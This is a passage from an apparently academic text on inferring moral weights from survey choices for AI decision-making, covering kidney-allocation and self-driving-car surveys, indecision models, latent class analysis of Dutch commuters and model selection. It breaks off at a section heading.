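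Participants also had different reasons for using the same feature. Some used past drinking or smoking to predict whether a patient would take care of the new kidney, and others used it to hold the patient responsible for past behavior. A survey that records only choices gives both groups the same weight for drinking. McElfresh and colleagues told their participants that the operation almost always succeeds, which makes drinking less relevant as a predictor. The weight they found for drinking may therefore reflect blame more than it would have if participants had not been told this.

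Every scenario also leaves out most of the details of a real situation. Szabo and Modgil imagine survey respondents who judge that a self-driving car in a tunnel should swerve into the wall, probably killing its passenger, to spare three pedestrians. A real tunnel might be wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall instead, with some risk to the passenger and to one pedestrian. The respondents never considered this option, and they may no longer think the car has a duty to sacrifice the passenger if it is available.

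### Letting earlier answers choose the next question

Random pairs waste some of a respondent's time. Someone who has just chosen patient A over patient B probably values a dependent at more than two years of waiting. A sensible next question would use a pair that is evenly matched if a dependent is worth four years, and later questions would move up or down depending on her answer. This kind of adaptive questioning is called active learning. A program fits a model to the answers so far, finds the pair whose answer would improve the model most, asks about that pair and refits the model.

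Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, compared two versions of this procedure against choosing pairs at random. One version picks the pair for which the current model's prediction is closest to a tie. The other, which is Bayesian, keeps track of many sets of weights that fit the answers so far and picks the pair whose answer is expected to narrow them down most.

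Both versions assume that the person's preferences stay the same during the survey, that the model has the right form, and that the answers are not too noisy. Keswani and colleagues broke each assumption in turn with simulated respondents, who answered up to 50 questions. They then checked how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 further choices.

A change of mind had little lasting effect when there were few features. In one simulation with five features, the respondent switched after ten answers to using only the feature that mattered most to her, and the Bayesian version was ahead of random questioning again within about ten more answers. With ten features and a switch after 20 or 30 answers, both active versions did no better than random questioning for the rest of the survey, and sometimes did worse. They had been selecting questions based on preferences the respondent no longer held.

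Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the model was badly wrong. Some simulated respondents followed if-then rules, such as rating a patient higher for being over 50, whatever the exact age, while the program assumed a weighted sum. With few features, the active versions did no better than random questioning in these cases. They still helped when respondents departed only slightly from the weighted sum, for example when a few features affected each other's importance.

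The effect of noise depended on its source. If respondents had fixed weights but sometimes made mistakes when comparing two patients, the Bayesian version kept its advantage even with a lot of noise. If the weights themselves changed from one question to the next, neither active version offered much benefit.

These were simulations, and nobody knows how often real people behave like the worst cases. But the interviews give some reason for concern, since half of the participants used thresholds or similar rules and four of the twenty changed their opinions as they talked. A cautious designer could discount the earliest answers or allow for interactions between features, as Keswani and colleagues suggest. The version that looks for ties also steers each respondent towards pairs whose options she finds nearly equal, and those may well be the pairs on which she would rather not choose.

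### Whose views, measured how, combined how

McElfresh and colleagues put their questions to American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who had good records from at least 500 earlier tasks. In the smaller study, 68 per cent were male and 82 per cent were white, and their average age was 35. Being convenient to recruit gives them no special claim to decide who gets a kidney.

Baum (2020) argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that anyone who wants a machine to follow society's views must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

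Baum illustrates standing with the speed of a self-driving car. Driving fast suits the occupants, but driving efficiently benefits almost everyone else, and one study found that programming alone changed a car's energy efficiency by 13 per cent. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, the people who live with its pollution have no say. Similar problems arise with children (about a quarter of the world's population is under 15) and with future generations and animals, whose views nobody can survey. For example, livestock have no standing if the robots on a factory farm learn their values only from humans.

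People's values are hard to measure because they are not always consistent. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which estimated discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. A negative rate means that people care more about the future than the present, and an infinite rate means that they do not care about the future at all. Much of this variation seems to come from the methods. Baum also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that copied her driving would speed, while one that followed her answer about how she ought to drive would save fuel. Designers could defend either as following her true view.

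Aggregation is hard partly because some people hold values they refuse to trade off. One person may think heavy pollution is wrong whatever the benefits, and another may think the same about restricting drivers. A formula that gives both views finite weights misrepresents both people. A system with no explicit formula still aggregates people's views. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, so a vocal minority taught it to be obscene.

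Baum concludes that designers cannot "let the AI figure it out", because they have to settle these matters before the machine can learn from anyone. Democracies have the same problem. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

Baum takes this as a reason to think that the choice between following society's views and programming a fixed ethical theory matters less than it seems. This is partly right, since a designer who excludes future generations from a survey has made much the same decision as one who programs a utilitarian machine to ignore them. But Baum also grants that using people's views can limit how much designers impose their own. Designers who choose the respondents and the questions still leave the answers open, provided that respondents can give the answer they want.

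### The missing option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine did not give people the option to treat lives equally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this mattered. They asked about 3,000 people, from roughly representative samples in the United States and Britain, how to program a self-driving car, with each question about one feature of the people at risk. The results cover the 2,352 people who passed the attention checks. About half of them had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The others could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

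Of the people who had to choose, 87.7 per cent would save the women, but 97.9 per cent of those offered a third option, equal treatment, took it. Equal treatment was the most common answer for every feature except the number of lives.

Random guessing cannot explain the first figure. Since the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, about 98 per cent of the first group would presumably have liked the equal option too. If those people had all picked at random, only about 51 per cent of the group would have saved the women. So most of them must have leaned towards women when forced to choose, even though they did not want a car to act on it. Bigman and Gray similarly argue that a survey that forced people to choose between black and white victims might reveal a racial bias, but that this would not show that people want racist cars.

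Awad and colleagues replied in the same issue of *Nature*. They noted that the word "kill" appears in the first two options but not in the third, which makes the third more attractive. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. In a second study, Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral description, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment then fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The wording explains only part of that support, because 92.6 per cent still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7 per cent wanted it to ignore social status.

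Awad and colleagues also defended their use of pairs by noting that each dilemma varied several features at once, so people who thought age should not count could base their choices on something else. If millions had done so, the preference for the young would have disappeared from the results. This defence is fair if the aim is to measure weights, because asking about one feature at a time shows which way people lean, but not how much else they would give up for it. Support for women was nearly unanimous in Bigman and Gray's forced group but weak in the Moral Machine, where other features also varied.

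Further unpublished data came from a page that Moral Machine visitors could open after their 13 dilemmas. It had a slider for each feature, which they could set anywhere between, for example, saving the young and saving the old, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who used this page, the preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for law-abiding pedestrians remained strong. The most common setting was equal treatment for gender, fitness, staying on course versus swerving, and pedestrians versus passengers. Only social status showed a clear gap between the dilemmas and the sliders. People had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but most treated status as irrelevant on the sliders.

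The sliders may also have biased the answers, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's earlier choices. However, the pattern was the same among users who moved the slider. Both teams found evidence that people do not want cars to consider gender or social status. Their results on age conflict, with about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants choosing equal treatment while the slider users favoured the young.

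Equal treatment is also hard to express in a choice between two outcomes because it concerns the car's policy as a whole. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, call such priorities inseparable. For example, someone may want a rule that does not harm one group disproportionately. Whether sparing a given person fits that aim depends on whom the rule spares in all the other cases, which a respondent looking at one pair cannot know. Flanigan and Si prove that some such priorities cannot be detected from people's answers to pairwise comparisons, however many they answer.

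### What happened when people could flip a coin

People who decline to choose because they want equal treatment may be sure of their view, while others decline because they cannot decide. Analysts have often assumed that people are undecided only when the two options seem about equally good, and that a forced answer is therefore a random pick that does little harm. McElfresh and colleagues tested that assumption in their smaller study, Study 1.

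Two groups answered the same 15 questions about pairs of kidney patients. The 62 people in the first group could answer "flip a coin", while the 60 in the second had to pick a patient. (An appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59, but the vote totals match 62 and 60.) The first group chose the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or about 30 per cent. Language models rarely choose a similar option when offered one, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025).

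For each question, McElfresh and colleagues called the patient with more votes the majority patient and the other the minority patient. An analyst can drop the coin flips or count each one as half a vote for each patient. The table compares these two methods with the group that had no coin option. The last column gives the gap in value that the logit formula would imply if each total had come from a single question.

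| Coin flips | Majority votes | Minority votes | Minority share | Implied gap in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 581 | 74 | 11.3% | 2.06 |
| Split in half | 718.5 | 211.5 | 22.7% | 1.22 |
| Not allowed | 751 | 149 | 16.6% | 1.62 |

McElfresh and colleagues tested two hypotheses about people who flipped a coin instead of choosing, and rejected both at the 1 per cent level. If people flipped only when they saw no difference, splitting the flips should reproduce the forced result, but it gives the minority patients too many votes. If the undecided would have voted like everyone else, dropping the flips should reproduce it, but this gives those patients too few. The test apparently treats a person's 15 answers as independent. They are not, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the 1 per cent level suggests.

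We can estimate from the table how the undecided would have chosen without the option of a coin flip. Assuming that the two groups were alike, and that those who picked a patient would have made the same choice anyway, about 71 per cent of the coin flips would have become votes for the majority patient. Among the answers that named a patient, the figure was 89 per cent, so the undecided leaned the same way but less strongly.

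Question 10 shows this most clearly. With the coin available, 22 people chose one patient, 5 chose the other and 35 flipped. Without it, the vote was 54 to 6. The team gives a similar example of two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. Participants who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. A machine trained on the forced answers would deny a kidney to the heavier drinker almost every time, even though most people did not want one drink a week to decide the matter.

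In Study 1, both groups favoured the same patient on each of the 15 questions, so a simple majority vote would have given the same result under any of these methods. The method might change the result when votes are closer. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 stakeholders who split 10 to 6 in favour of option X when they have to choose. With indecision allowed, X gets 4 votes, Y gets 5 and 7 people abstain, so Y wins whether we drop the abstentions or split them equally. A machine that averages values would also use the size of the gap, which in Study 1 ranges from 1.22 to 2.06 depending only on how the analyst treats the coin-flip answers.

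### Five explanations for a coin flip

To find out why people are indecisive, McElfresh and colleagues turned several theories from psychology, philosophy and economics into models. Each model gives a score to all three answers, S_1 for patient i, S_2 for patient j and S_0 for the coin. The probability of answer r then follows a logit formula with three options:

P(r) = exp(S_r) / (exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + exp(S_2))

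The scores depend on the two patients' utilities, u_i and u_j, and on a personal threshold, λ. S_2 is always S_1 with the patients swapped. In the table, "abs" means the size of a difference regardless of its sign, and "min" means the smallest of several numbers.

| Model | The person flips when | Score for patient i | Score for the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-δ (difference) | the patients are close in value | u_i − u_j | λ |
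| Max-δ (difference) | the patients are far apart in value | u_i − u_j | 2 × abs(u_i − u_j) − λ |
| Min-U (desirability) | neither patient seems good enough | u_i | λ |
| Max-U (desirability) | both patients have strong claims | u_i | 2 × min(u_i, u_j) − λ |
| Dom (conflict) | neither patient is better on every feature | min over features of (i's value − j's value) | λ |

Min-δ is the usual assumption in mathematical form. If λ is 0.5 and patient i is better by 1, the scores for i, j and the coin are 1, −1 and 0.5. The person then chooses them with probabilities of 57, 8 and 35 per cent. The coin's probability rises to 45 per cent if the patients are equally good and falls to 8 per cent if i is better by 3.

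In the other models, people flip a coin for different reasons. Under Max-U, someone flips because it would be painful to turn down either patient. Under Dom, she flips because one patient is younger and the other has more children, and she will not weigh age against number of children. McElfresh and colleagues included Max-δ for completeness, though it seems strange for people to refuse to choose when one patient is clearly the better choice.

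They also had to model what indecisive people do when the survey offers no coin flip. They assumed that such a person sometimes picks at random and sometimes thinks again until she reaches a definite answer. In Study 1, a roughly even mix of the two would reproduce the forced-choice result.

Study 2 tested the models on the 40-pair survey. After exclusions, each group had 132 people. The team removed another 26 from the group with the coin because they never used it, which left 106. The team fitted every model to 20 of each person's answers and checked it on the other 20. They also fitted three models that contain no theory of indecision: the standard logit, random choice and a small neural network. The table shows how many people each model fitted best.

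| Best-fitting model | Coin allowed (106 people) | Coin not allowed (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Min-δ | 29 | 26 |
| Max-δ | 11 | 31 |
| Min-U | 8 | 1 |
| Max-U | 22 | 1 |
| Dom | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random choice | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

When people could choose a coin flip, Min-δ was the most successful of the five indecision models, but it was the best model for only 29 of the 106 people. One of the other four fitted another 41 people better. The neural network did well for some people and badly for many others, probably because 20 answers are too few to train it. It also does not explain why anyone was undecided.

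These counts exaggerate the differences between the models. For the typical participant, Max-U gave the test answers an average probability of about 44 per cent, compared with 43 per cent for Min-δ, 41 per cent for the standard logit and 33 per cent for random choice. With gaps this small and only 20 test answers, some people's best model would probably change if they answered another 20 questions. The study gives good evidence that no single model suits everyone, but much weaker evidence about which model suits any particular person.

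Max-U fitted 22 people best in the group with the coin but only one in the group without it. Perhaps some people avoid choosing between two deserving patients when they can, and decide quite differently when they must. Or the assumption about forced answers may be wrong. McElfresh and colleagues say they cannot settle this with their data.

People may sometimes feel torn even though Dom failed, because Dom is a very strict model of conflict. With the levels used in Study 2, one patient is better than the other on all three features in only about 13 per cent of random pairs. With a threshold of zero, the model predicts that people would choose to flip the coin in most of the other pairs. The threshold can be lower, but other models of conflict might do better.

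The weights were more stable. Under every model, people in both groups generally favoured younger patients, lighter drinkers and patients with more dependents. McElfresh and colleagues also tried to predict whole groups' answers. For a panel of 20 known voters, a mixture of two indecision models tied with Max-U for the best predictions, slightly ahead of the standard logit. For a larger population that included people whose answers had not been used to fit the models, the neural network predicted best, and Min-δ again beat the logit.

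### Torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si offer a less strict account of conflict. They add up the evidence for each option separately instead of netting the features off against each other. In the pair from the interviews, if a respondent gives each dependent a weight of 2 and each year of waiting a weight of 1, patient A's three extra dependents count 6 in A's favour and patient B's six extra years count 6 in B's favour. She is torn because she has strong reasons on both sides. If the two patients were identical, the evidence would be 0 on each side and she would not care which of them got the kidney. The difference is zero in both cases, so a standard logit model predicts a 50 per cent chance that she will choose each patient.

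People seem to feel torn about such questions. Flanigan and Si searched the transcripts of Keswani and colleagues' 20 interviews for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or expressing discomfort, and found that 18 of the interviews contained at least one. One participant, weighing ten more years of life for a parent against twenty for someone without dependents, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

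Flanigan and Si simulated what happens when people like this have to answer anyway. Their simulated respondents chose between patients with five features. When undecided, some picked at random, some went by the feature they cared about most, and some favoured the patient most similar to themselves. The program that estimated their weights assumed they were answering in the usual way. Its estimates were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error, whereas the error was negligible for respondents who did answer that way. Respondents who went by the feature they cared about most appeared to care about it even more than they did, and the estimated weights reflected the bias of those who favoured patients like themselves.

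The errors did little damage to decisions on average, because slightly wrong weights still lead to the right patient most of the time. They are less of a concern when a machine only has to choose than when someone wants to treat the weights as a record of what people value, or to use their size in an average.

Letting the simulated respondents report indecision removed the need for guesswork and made learning considerably faster. The most obvious reason is that a report of indecision indicates that the pair lies near the respondent's balance point. A single "cannot decide" button was useful even without separate buttons for being torn and being indifferent.

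But McElfresh and colleagues' survey had a single button for flipping a coin, so it recorded the same answer whatever people's reasons were. Among those who flipped a coin between the patient with three drinks and the one with four, some may have seen no real difference, and some may have been torn. Others may have been unwilling to decide who lives, or quite certain that no one should be denied a kidney over one extra drink.

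## Inferring moral weights and groups from choices

In the survey behind Martinho and colleagues' policy machine, respondents had to support or oppose each road policy, with no option to leave the choice to a coin flip. Opposing a policy meant keeping things as they were. Chorus, Pudāne and colleagues had collected the answers in February 2017 for a different study, *Taboo trade-off aversion* (2018), which tested whether people object at all to trading safety for money or time.

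The 99 respondents belonged to a commercial online panel and received a small payment. All of them commuted by car at least three times a week. There were 63 men and 36 women, with an average age of 49. Each policy changed four things, for better or worse:

- vehicle tax, by €300 a year for every car owner, "including yourself"
- travel time, by 20 minutes per working day for every car commuter, again "including yourself"
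- serious traffic injuries, by 100 a year in the whole country
- traffic deaths, by 5 a year in the whole country

Four features with two levels each make 16 policies. Every participant judged all 16 in random order, which gave 1,584 answers. The team had used a 30-person pilot to set the size of each change so that the features would matter about equally. The weight for "tax" is therefore the weight of a €300 change, and the weight for "deaths" is that of a change of five deaths.

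Almost everyone (98 per cent) supported the policy that reduced taxes, journey times, injuries and deaths, and 2 per cent supported the one that increased all four. When safer roads came with higher taxes and longer journeys, 44 per cent were in favour. The reverse policy, which saved money and time but caused more injuries and deaths, had 29 per cent support.

### One set of weights for everybody

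The simplest analysis assumes that all respondents share the same moral weights. The value of a policy is then

V = β_tax × x_tax + β_time × x_time + β_inj × x_inj + β_fat × x_fat

Each x is +1 if the policy increases a feature and −1 if it reduces it, and each β is that feature's weight. A fifth number, the value of opposing the policy, captures any general preference for leaving things alone. Chorus and colleagues estimated weights of −0.98 for tax, −0.52 for travel time, −1.11 for injuries and −0.79 for deaths, and a value of 0.93 for opposing.

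The policy that saves money and time at the expense of safety has a value of 0.98 + 0.52 − 1.11 − 0.79 = −0.40. The alternative has a value of 0.93, so the logit formula predicts 21 per cent support for the policy, well below the actual 29 per cent. Perhaps a determined minority favoured the policy while most of the others were firmly against it, a split that one set of weights cannot describe.

### A few hidden groups

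A latent class model can describe such a split because each of its hidden groups, or classes, has its own weights. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group and doesn't define the groups in advance by age or politics.

A designer can still detect moral groups if each person answers more than one question. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 people chose the safer road policy. Suppose they all answer a second, equivalent question. If everyone leans mildly towards safety, with a 73% chance of choosing it each time, about 39 people will switch sides. If they form two firm camps, hardly anyone will.

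In the model, the weights of each class t determine the probability P_t(a) that a member chooses action a. Each class also has a share P(t), the fraction of the population that belongs to it. To make sure that the shares are positive and add up to 1, the analyst calculates them from a second logit formula, with one score s_t per class:

P(t) = exp(s_t) / Σ_k exp(s_k)

Only differences between the scores matter, so she fixes one of them at 0. With three classes, Martinho and colleagues estimated the other two at 1.54 and 0.442, which gives shares of 13.8, 64.6 and 21.5 per cent. The probability that a randomly drawn person chooses a is the average over the classes:

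P(a) = Σ_t P(t) × P_t(a)

The estimated support for the policy that sacrifices safety is 91.9, 2.8 and 59.7 per cent in the three classes. The average weighted by class share is 27 per cent, much closer to the truth than the 21 per cent from a single set of weights.

This formula covers one answer. A person stays in the same class for all 16 of hers, so the probability of her whole series of answers is

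L_n = Σ_t P(t) × Π_s P_t(a_ns)

Here a_ns is person n's answer to question s, and Π multiplies the probabilities of her 16 answers. Multiplying L_n over all 99 people gives the likelihood of the data. Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the values of all the unknowns together. A model with three classes has 17 unknowns, five per class and two for the shares. The search can stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall, so analysts usually repeat it from several starting points.

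The model estimates only the probability that a person belongs to each class. Someone who supports the policy that sacrifices safety has about a 46 per cent chance of belonging to the smallest class and a 47 per cent chance of belonging to the middle-sized one. If she also supports a policy that cuts taxes but makes everything else worse, including travel time, her chance of belonging to the smallest class rises to 95 per cent.

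### The financially-driven, the want-it-alls and the efficient

Martinho and colleagues named the classes after their most prominent weights. An asterisk marks estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| | Financially-driven | Want-it-alls | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class share | 14% | 65% | 22% |
| Vehicle tax (€300 a year) | −2.56* | −0.97* | −1.02* |
| Travel time (20 minutes a day) | −0.12 | −0.33* | −1.72* |
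| Serious injuries (100 a year) | −0.21 | −1.92* | −0.75* |
| Deaths (5 a year) | −0.56 | −1.41* | −0.36 |
| Opposing the policy | −0.52 | 1.52* | 1.24* |

The table's tax estimate is two and a half times as large for the financially-driven as for the want-it-alls, but this may only mean that the financially-driven answered more consistently, not that they dislike taxes more. Ratios of estimates within a class avoid this problem because the effect of noise cancels out. We can therefore calculate how much extra vehicle tax per year would offset each improvement, assuming that value rises in proportion to the amount.

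| Improvement | Financially-driven | Want-it-alls | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes less travel per working day | €14 | €102 | €506 |
| 100 fewer serious injuries a year | €24 | €596 | €219 |
| 5 fewer deaths a year | €66 | €437 | €106 |

The want-it-alls would accept almost six times as much tax for fewer injuries as for shorter journeys, while the efficient would accept more than twice as much for shorter journeys as for fewer injuries. According to Martinho and colleagues, the want-it-alls are especially concerned about serious injuries, but this depends on the sizes of the changes in the survey. Per person affected, this class gives a death about 15 times as much weight as a serious injury.

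The description of the financially-driven class is less certain. Martinho and colleagues write that its members care only about lowering the tax, but the class represents about 14 people, and with so few answers even a real concern may not reach statistical significance. The estimated weight for deaths is −0.56, with a standard error of 0.30. This is compatible with both complete indifference and a weight of −1.1, at which five deaths would count almost half as much as €300. The efficient class's weight for deaths has the same p-value, 0.06, but the paper describes that weight only as having low significance.

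The class shares are uncertain too, which matters for a machine that uses them as its credences. The score of 0.442 that makes the efficient class larger than the financially-driven one has a standard error of 0.425, so the data don't establish which class is larger.

### Three classes, four, or none

A model with more classes always fits at least as well, because it has more numbers to adjust. Researchers usually decide when to stop with the help of the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), which adds a penalty for complexity:

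BIC = k × ln N − 2 × ln L

Here k is the number of estimated values, N the number of observations and L the likelihood at its maximum. Lower is better.

| Classes | Estimated values | Log-likelihood | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −721.2 | 1479 |
| 2 | 11 | −659.6 | 1400 |
| 3 | 17 | −622.1 | 1370 |
| 4 | 23 | −595.8 | 1361 |

Each additional class adds six parameters, which raises the BIC by 6 × ln 1,584, or about 44 points. The fourth class improved the fit enough to offset this with a reduction of 53 points, so the BIC was still falling at four classes, the most that Martinho and colleagues fitted. They thought four or more classes would be too many to interpret meaningfully, and turned to a simpler measure, the improvement in log-likelihood as a percentage of the one-class figure. The third class added 5.2 per cent and the fourth 3.7, just under the 4 per cent that they treated as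 substantial. Measured against the three-class model instead, the fourth class would have added 4.2 per cent, which is above that threshold.

Their BIC also counts every answer as a separate observation, though 16 answers from one commuter contain less information than 16 answers from 16 commuters. Setting N to the number of people instead lowers the penalty per class to 28 points and increases the four-class model's lead from 9 points to 25. The answers are public in Chorus, Pudane and colleagues' *Taboo trade off aversion Dataset*, so anyone could check how many classes can be added before the BIC stops falling.

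Researchers often choose the number of classes partly by interpretability, and with 99 respondents there is a case for not dividing them further. But when the classes stand for the moral views that a machine takes into account, stopping at three leaves out a fourth view that the data supported, because it would have been harder to describe. A larger survey can make the choice easier. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in four countries which ethical principles they valued in AI systems, and the BIC was lower for four classes than for three or five.

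Martinho and colleagues see their few classes as a compromise between a single set of weights, which ignores minorities, and a separate set for each person. They argue that separate sets would be too slow for a machine that has to decide in a split second, and would probably also be statistically inferior because the extra parameters would not explain enough. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest adequate explanation.

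The argument about speed is weak for a model this simple. Evaluating one option for a million people with five weights each takes about five million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in milliseconds. The statistical argument holds for the crudest kind of individual model, which would fit five free values for each of 99 people. The BIC penalty for those 495 values alone would be more than 3,600 points.

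Other methods need less data to estimate separate weights for each person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) does this by applying a hierarchical Bayesian model to Moral Machine answers. The model starts by assuming that each person's weights are typical of their group, then adjusts them to fit that person's answers. Because the group provides information about the individual, a few answers per person are enough for an estimate.

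Chorus and colleagues had tried something similar on the Dutch data. In one of their models, weights vary smoothly from person to person, and the program estimates only the centre and spread of each distribution. With ten estimated values, this model reached a log-likelihood of −585.6, better than the four-class model achieved with 23. Its BIC is about 1,245, more than 100 points below that of any latent class model. The model assumes a particular shape for the distributions and that nobody welcomes higher taxes or more deaths. Still, by the criterion that Martinho and colleagues recommend, the best available model of these commuters does not divide them into groups.

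The remaining argument for dividing people into groups is interpretability, and it is a good one. A citizen who wants to know what values a machine acts on can read a table with three columns and object to it, which is much harder to do with a set of overlapping curves. But she should know that the three columns simplify a population that may vary continuously, and that the want-it-alls may not be a distinct group.

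### Whether a class is a moral view

Martinho and colleagues say that a set of weights represents "a multidimensional moral theory", but they decline to match their classes to consequentialism, deontology or any other known theory. They call the weights moral because the trade-offs involve people's well-being.

This standard is very generous. The survey asked car commuters about a tax on car owners, including themselves. Someone who wants to keep €300 could have given the same answers as someone who believes that the state has no right to the money, or someone who worries about poorer drivers. The financially-driven class may contain all three kinds of people. Answers about travel time are ambiguous in the same way. Even concern for safety could be partly selfish, which Chorus and colleagues acknowledge they did not rule out, though the risk to any one respondent was tiny. *Identifying moral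 antecedents of decision-making in discrete choice models*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, says that choice models long had "a blind spot for morality". Fairness or loyalty can keep people from following their self-interest, but a standard model contains only weights and does not show which motives produced them.

Ordinary self-interest can reasonably have a place in public policy, since a tax cut does benefit people, but including it changes what the class share means. If 14 per cent of commuters want lower taxes for themselves, the share measures how many people have that interest, not the probability that taxes matter morally more than deaths. The sample makes this worse because it excluded people who walk or cycle to work, although traffic can kill them too.

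A class may not even represent an interest. In Carroll and colleagues' study, the largest class, with 47 per cent of respondents, has weights close to zero for all the principles, and only the weight for responsibility is statistically significant. They call its members "ethically disengaged" and suggest that these people trust institutions to take care of the ethics. That may be true, but people who click at random also end up with weights near zero, as do people who care about the principles but find the questions confusing, and the model puts them all in the same class.

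The model assumes that all three Dutch classes judge a policy by adding up its consequences, an assumption that Martinho and colleagues acknowledge taking from utilitarianism. The classes disagree about how much a death counts, but the model leaves out the disagreement between consequentialists and their opponents that led Bogosian to propose morally uncertain machines.

### Prohibitions and weighted sums

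Suppose a respondent thinks it is wrong to adopt any policy that causes additional deaths. A linear value function can reproduce her choices within the survey if the weight for deaths is larger than all the other weights together, because then no policy on the list can make up for five more deaths. This fails outside the survey, where a large enough tax cut would outweigh the deaths. Giving deaths an infinite weight would fix the problem, but her class would then determine every average that included it, however small the class was.

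The raw answers limit how common such a prohibition can have been. One policy reduced taxes, travel time and injuries but caused five more deaths, and 69 per cent supported it. If those people meant what they said, at most 31 per cent held that extra deaths are never acceptable. Many more could have refused to trade safety for money and time, since 71 per cent opposed the policy that did so. This answer alone does not show whether the opponents rejected the trade on principle or thought the policy gave up too much safety for what it saved.

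Martinho and colleagues suggest replacing the linear function in later work and name three candidates.

**Taboo trade-off aversion** is the one that Chorus and colleagues had designed the survey to test. The idea comes from psychology, where Philip Tetlock and others found that people resent exchanges between "sacred" values, such as life or friendship, and "secular" ones, such as money. You might travel for an hour to see a friend and also be willing to pay €20 to save an hour of travel, but you would probably be offended if the friend offered to come to you for €20. In the model, a policy gets a penalty τ if it worsens something sacred and improves something secular:

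V = Σ_m β_m × x_m + τ × I

Here I is 1 if the policy contains at least one such trade and 0 otherwise. Nine of the 16 road policies do. With the same weights for everybody, the estimated penalty was −0.44, nearly as large as the effect of 20 more minutes of travel per day. The evidence for it is modest. The penalty narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level in a two-sided test, and adding it improved the log-likelihood by less than two points, too little to lower the BIC. When the team let the weights and the penalty vary between people, adding the penalty improved the fit significantly, but by the BIC this improvement only roughly offset the two extra parameters.

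In *Taboo trade-off aversion in choice behaviors*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2025) found a much stronger effect in a survey of 708 Dutch people about health insurance. Without a penalty in the model, respondents appeared willing to pay €1.98 a month in higher premiums to save 1,000 lives. With the penalty, the figure fell to €0.57, but they appeared willing to pay another €20.26 a month to avoid a policy that lowered premiums but led to more patient deaths. In the linear model, respondents' objection to the trade had apparently inflated the estimated value of life. A second survey, of 691 people about organ transplants, found no significant penalty overall and only weak evidence of one in a class with 16 per cent of respondents. The researchers also fixed the penalty at zero in any class where the estimate was significantly positive, because that contradicted the theory. This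 may be a sensible way to deal with careless answers, but it also prevented those classes from counting as evidence against the theory.

The penalty is finite, so the model still permits a taboo trade when the benefits are large enough. It is also unclear whether a machine should adopt the penalty, because the estimate of τ is the same whether people dislike trading lives for money themselves or think the trade itself is wrong. In the first case, they may mind less when someone else decides, and Chorus and colleagues doubt that a government should count this discomfort when it imposes a policy without asking anyone. In the second, the objection still applies when a machine makes the trade.

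**Regret minimisation** assumes that people want to avoid wishing they had chosen something else. Chorus, in *Random regret and moral decision making*, presents it as a way to capture flexible decision rules. The regret of option i is a sum over all rivals j and all features m:

R_i = Σ_j Σ_m ln(1 + exp(β_m × (x_jm − x_im)))

A regret term is large where the rival is better and close to zero where it is worse. A serious disadvantage therefore adds more regret than an equal advantage removes, which favours compromises. Suppose three policies have safety and savings scores of (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4), and both weights are 1. A linear model gives each policy a one-third chance of being chosen, while the regret model gives the middle policy a chance of about 75 per cent.

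With only two options, the terms cancel and leave the ordinary logit formula, so the Dutch survey could not have detected regret. The model also implies that if the third policy is withdrawn, the first two are tied again, although neither has changed. Many people would find it odd for a machine's moral ranking of two policies to depend on a third that nobody chooses.

**Lexicographic choice** comes closest to giving one feature absolute priority. The person compares options on the most important feature and looks at the next one only to break a tie. Someone who puts deaths first would accept higher taxes, longer journeys and 100 more serious injuries to save five lives. Only 4 per cent of the Dutch respondents supported that policy, so hardly any of them can have followed this rule strictly. The rule only ranks options, so the plain average cannot be used with it.

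People also depart from a weighted sum in ways other than these three. In *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) fitted a separate model to each of 55 people who had chosen between kidney patients. Each model has a curve for every feature, which can be straight, flatten out or jump at a threshold, and one feature can change the curve for another. The Dutch survey could not have revealed such curves, because each feature had only two levels and a straight line fits any two points.

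These models correctly predicted 90 per cent of the answers that were not used to fit them, in both of the studies that supplied the data. An ordinary linear model predicted 90 per cent in one study and 89 per cent in the other. Predictive accuracy is therefore weak evidence of which rule a person follows. One participant gave great weight to whether a patient had any dependents, gave little weight to additional ones, and considered the years of life a patient would gain only if the patient had none. The linear model predicted this person's choices almost as well as the model that captured this rule, with 76 per cent accuracy against 78. But the linear model gives every additional dependent the same weight, so a machine that relied on it would strongly favour a patient with four dependents over a patient with one, although this participant saw little difference between them.

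## What happens when the groups are averaged

The three Dutch classes value road policies very differently, but a machine that makes policy for all of them needs a single ranking. Martinho and colleagues produce one with the expected choiceworthiness formula, using the class shares as credences. They call a machine that uses the resulting scores "morally uncertain" and compare it with a "morally certain" machine that uses one set of weights estimated for everybody.

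### Five thousand pairs of policies

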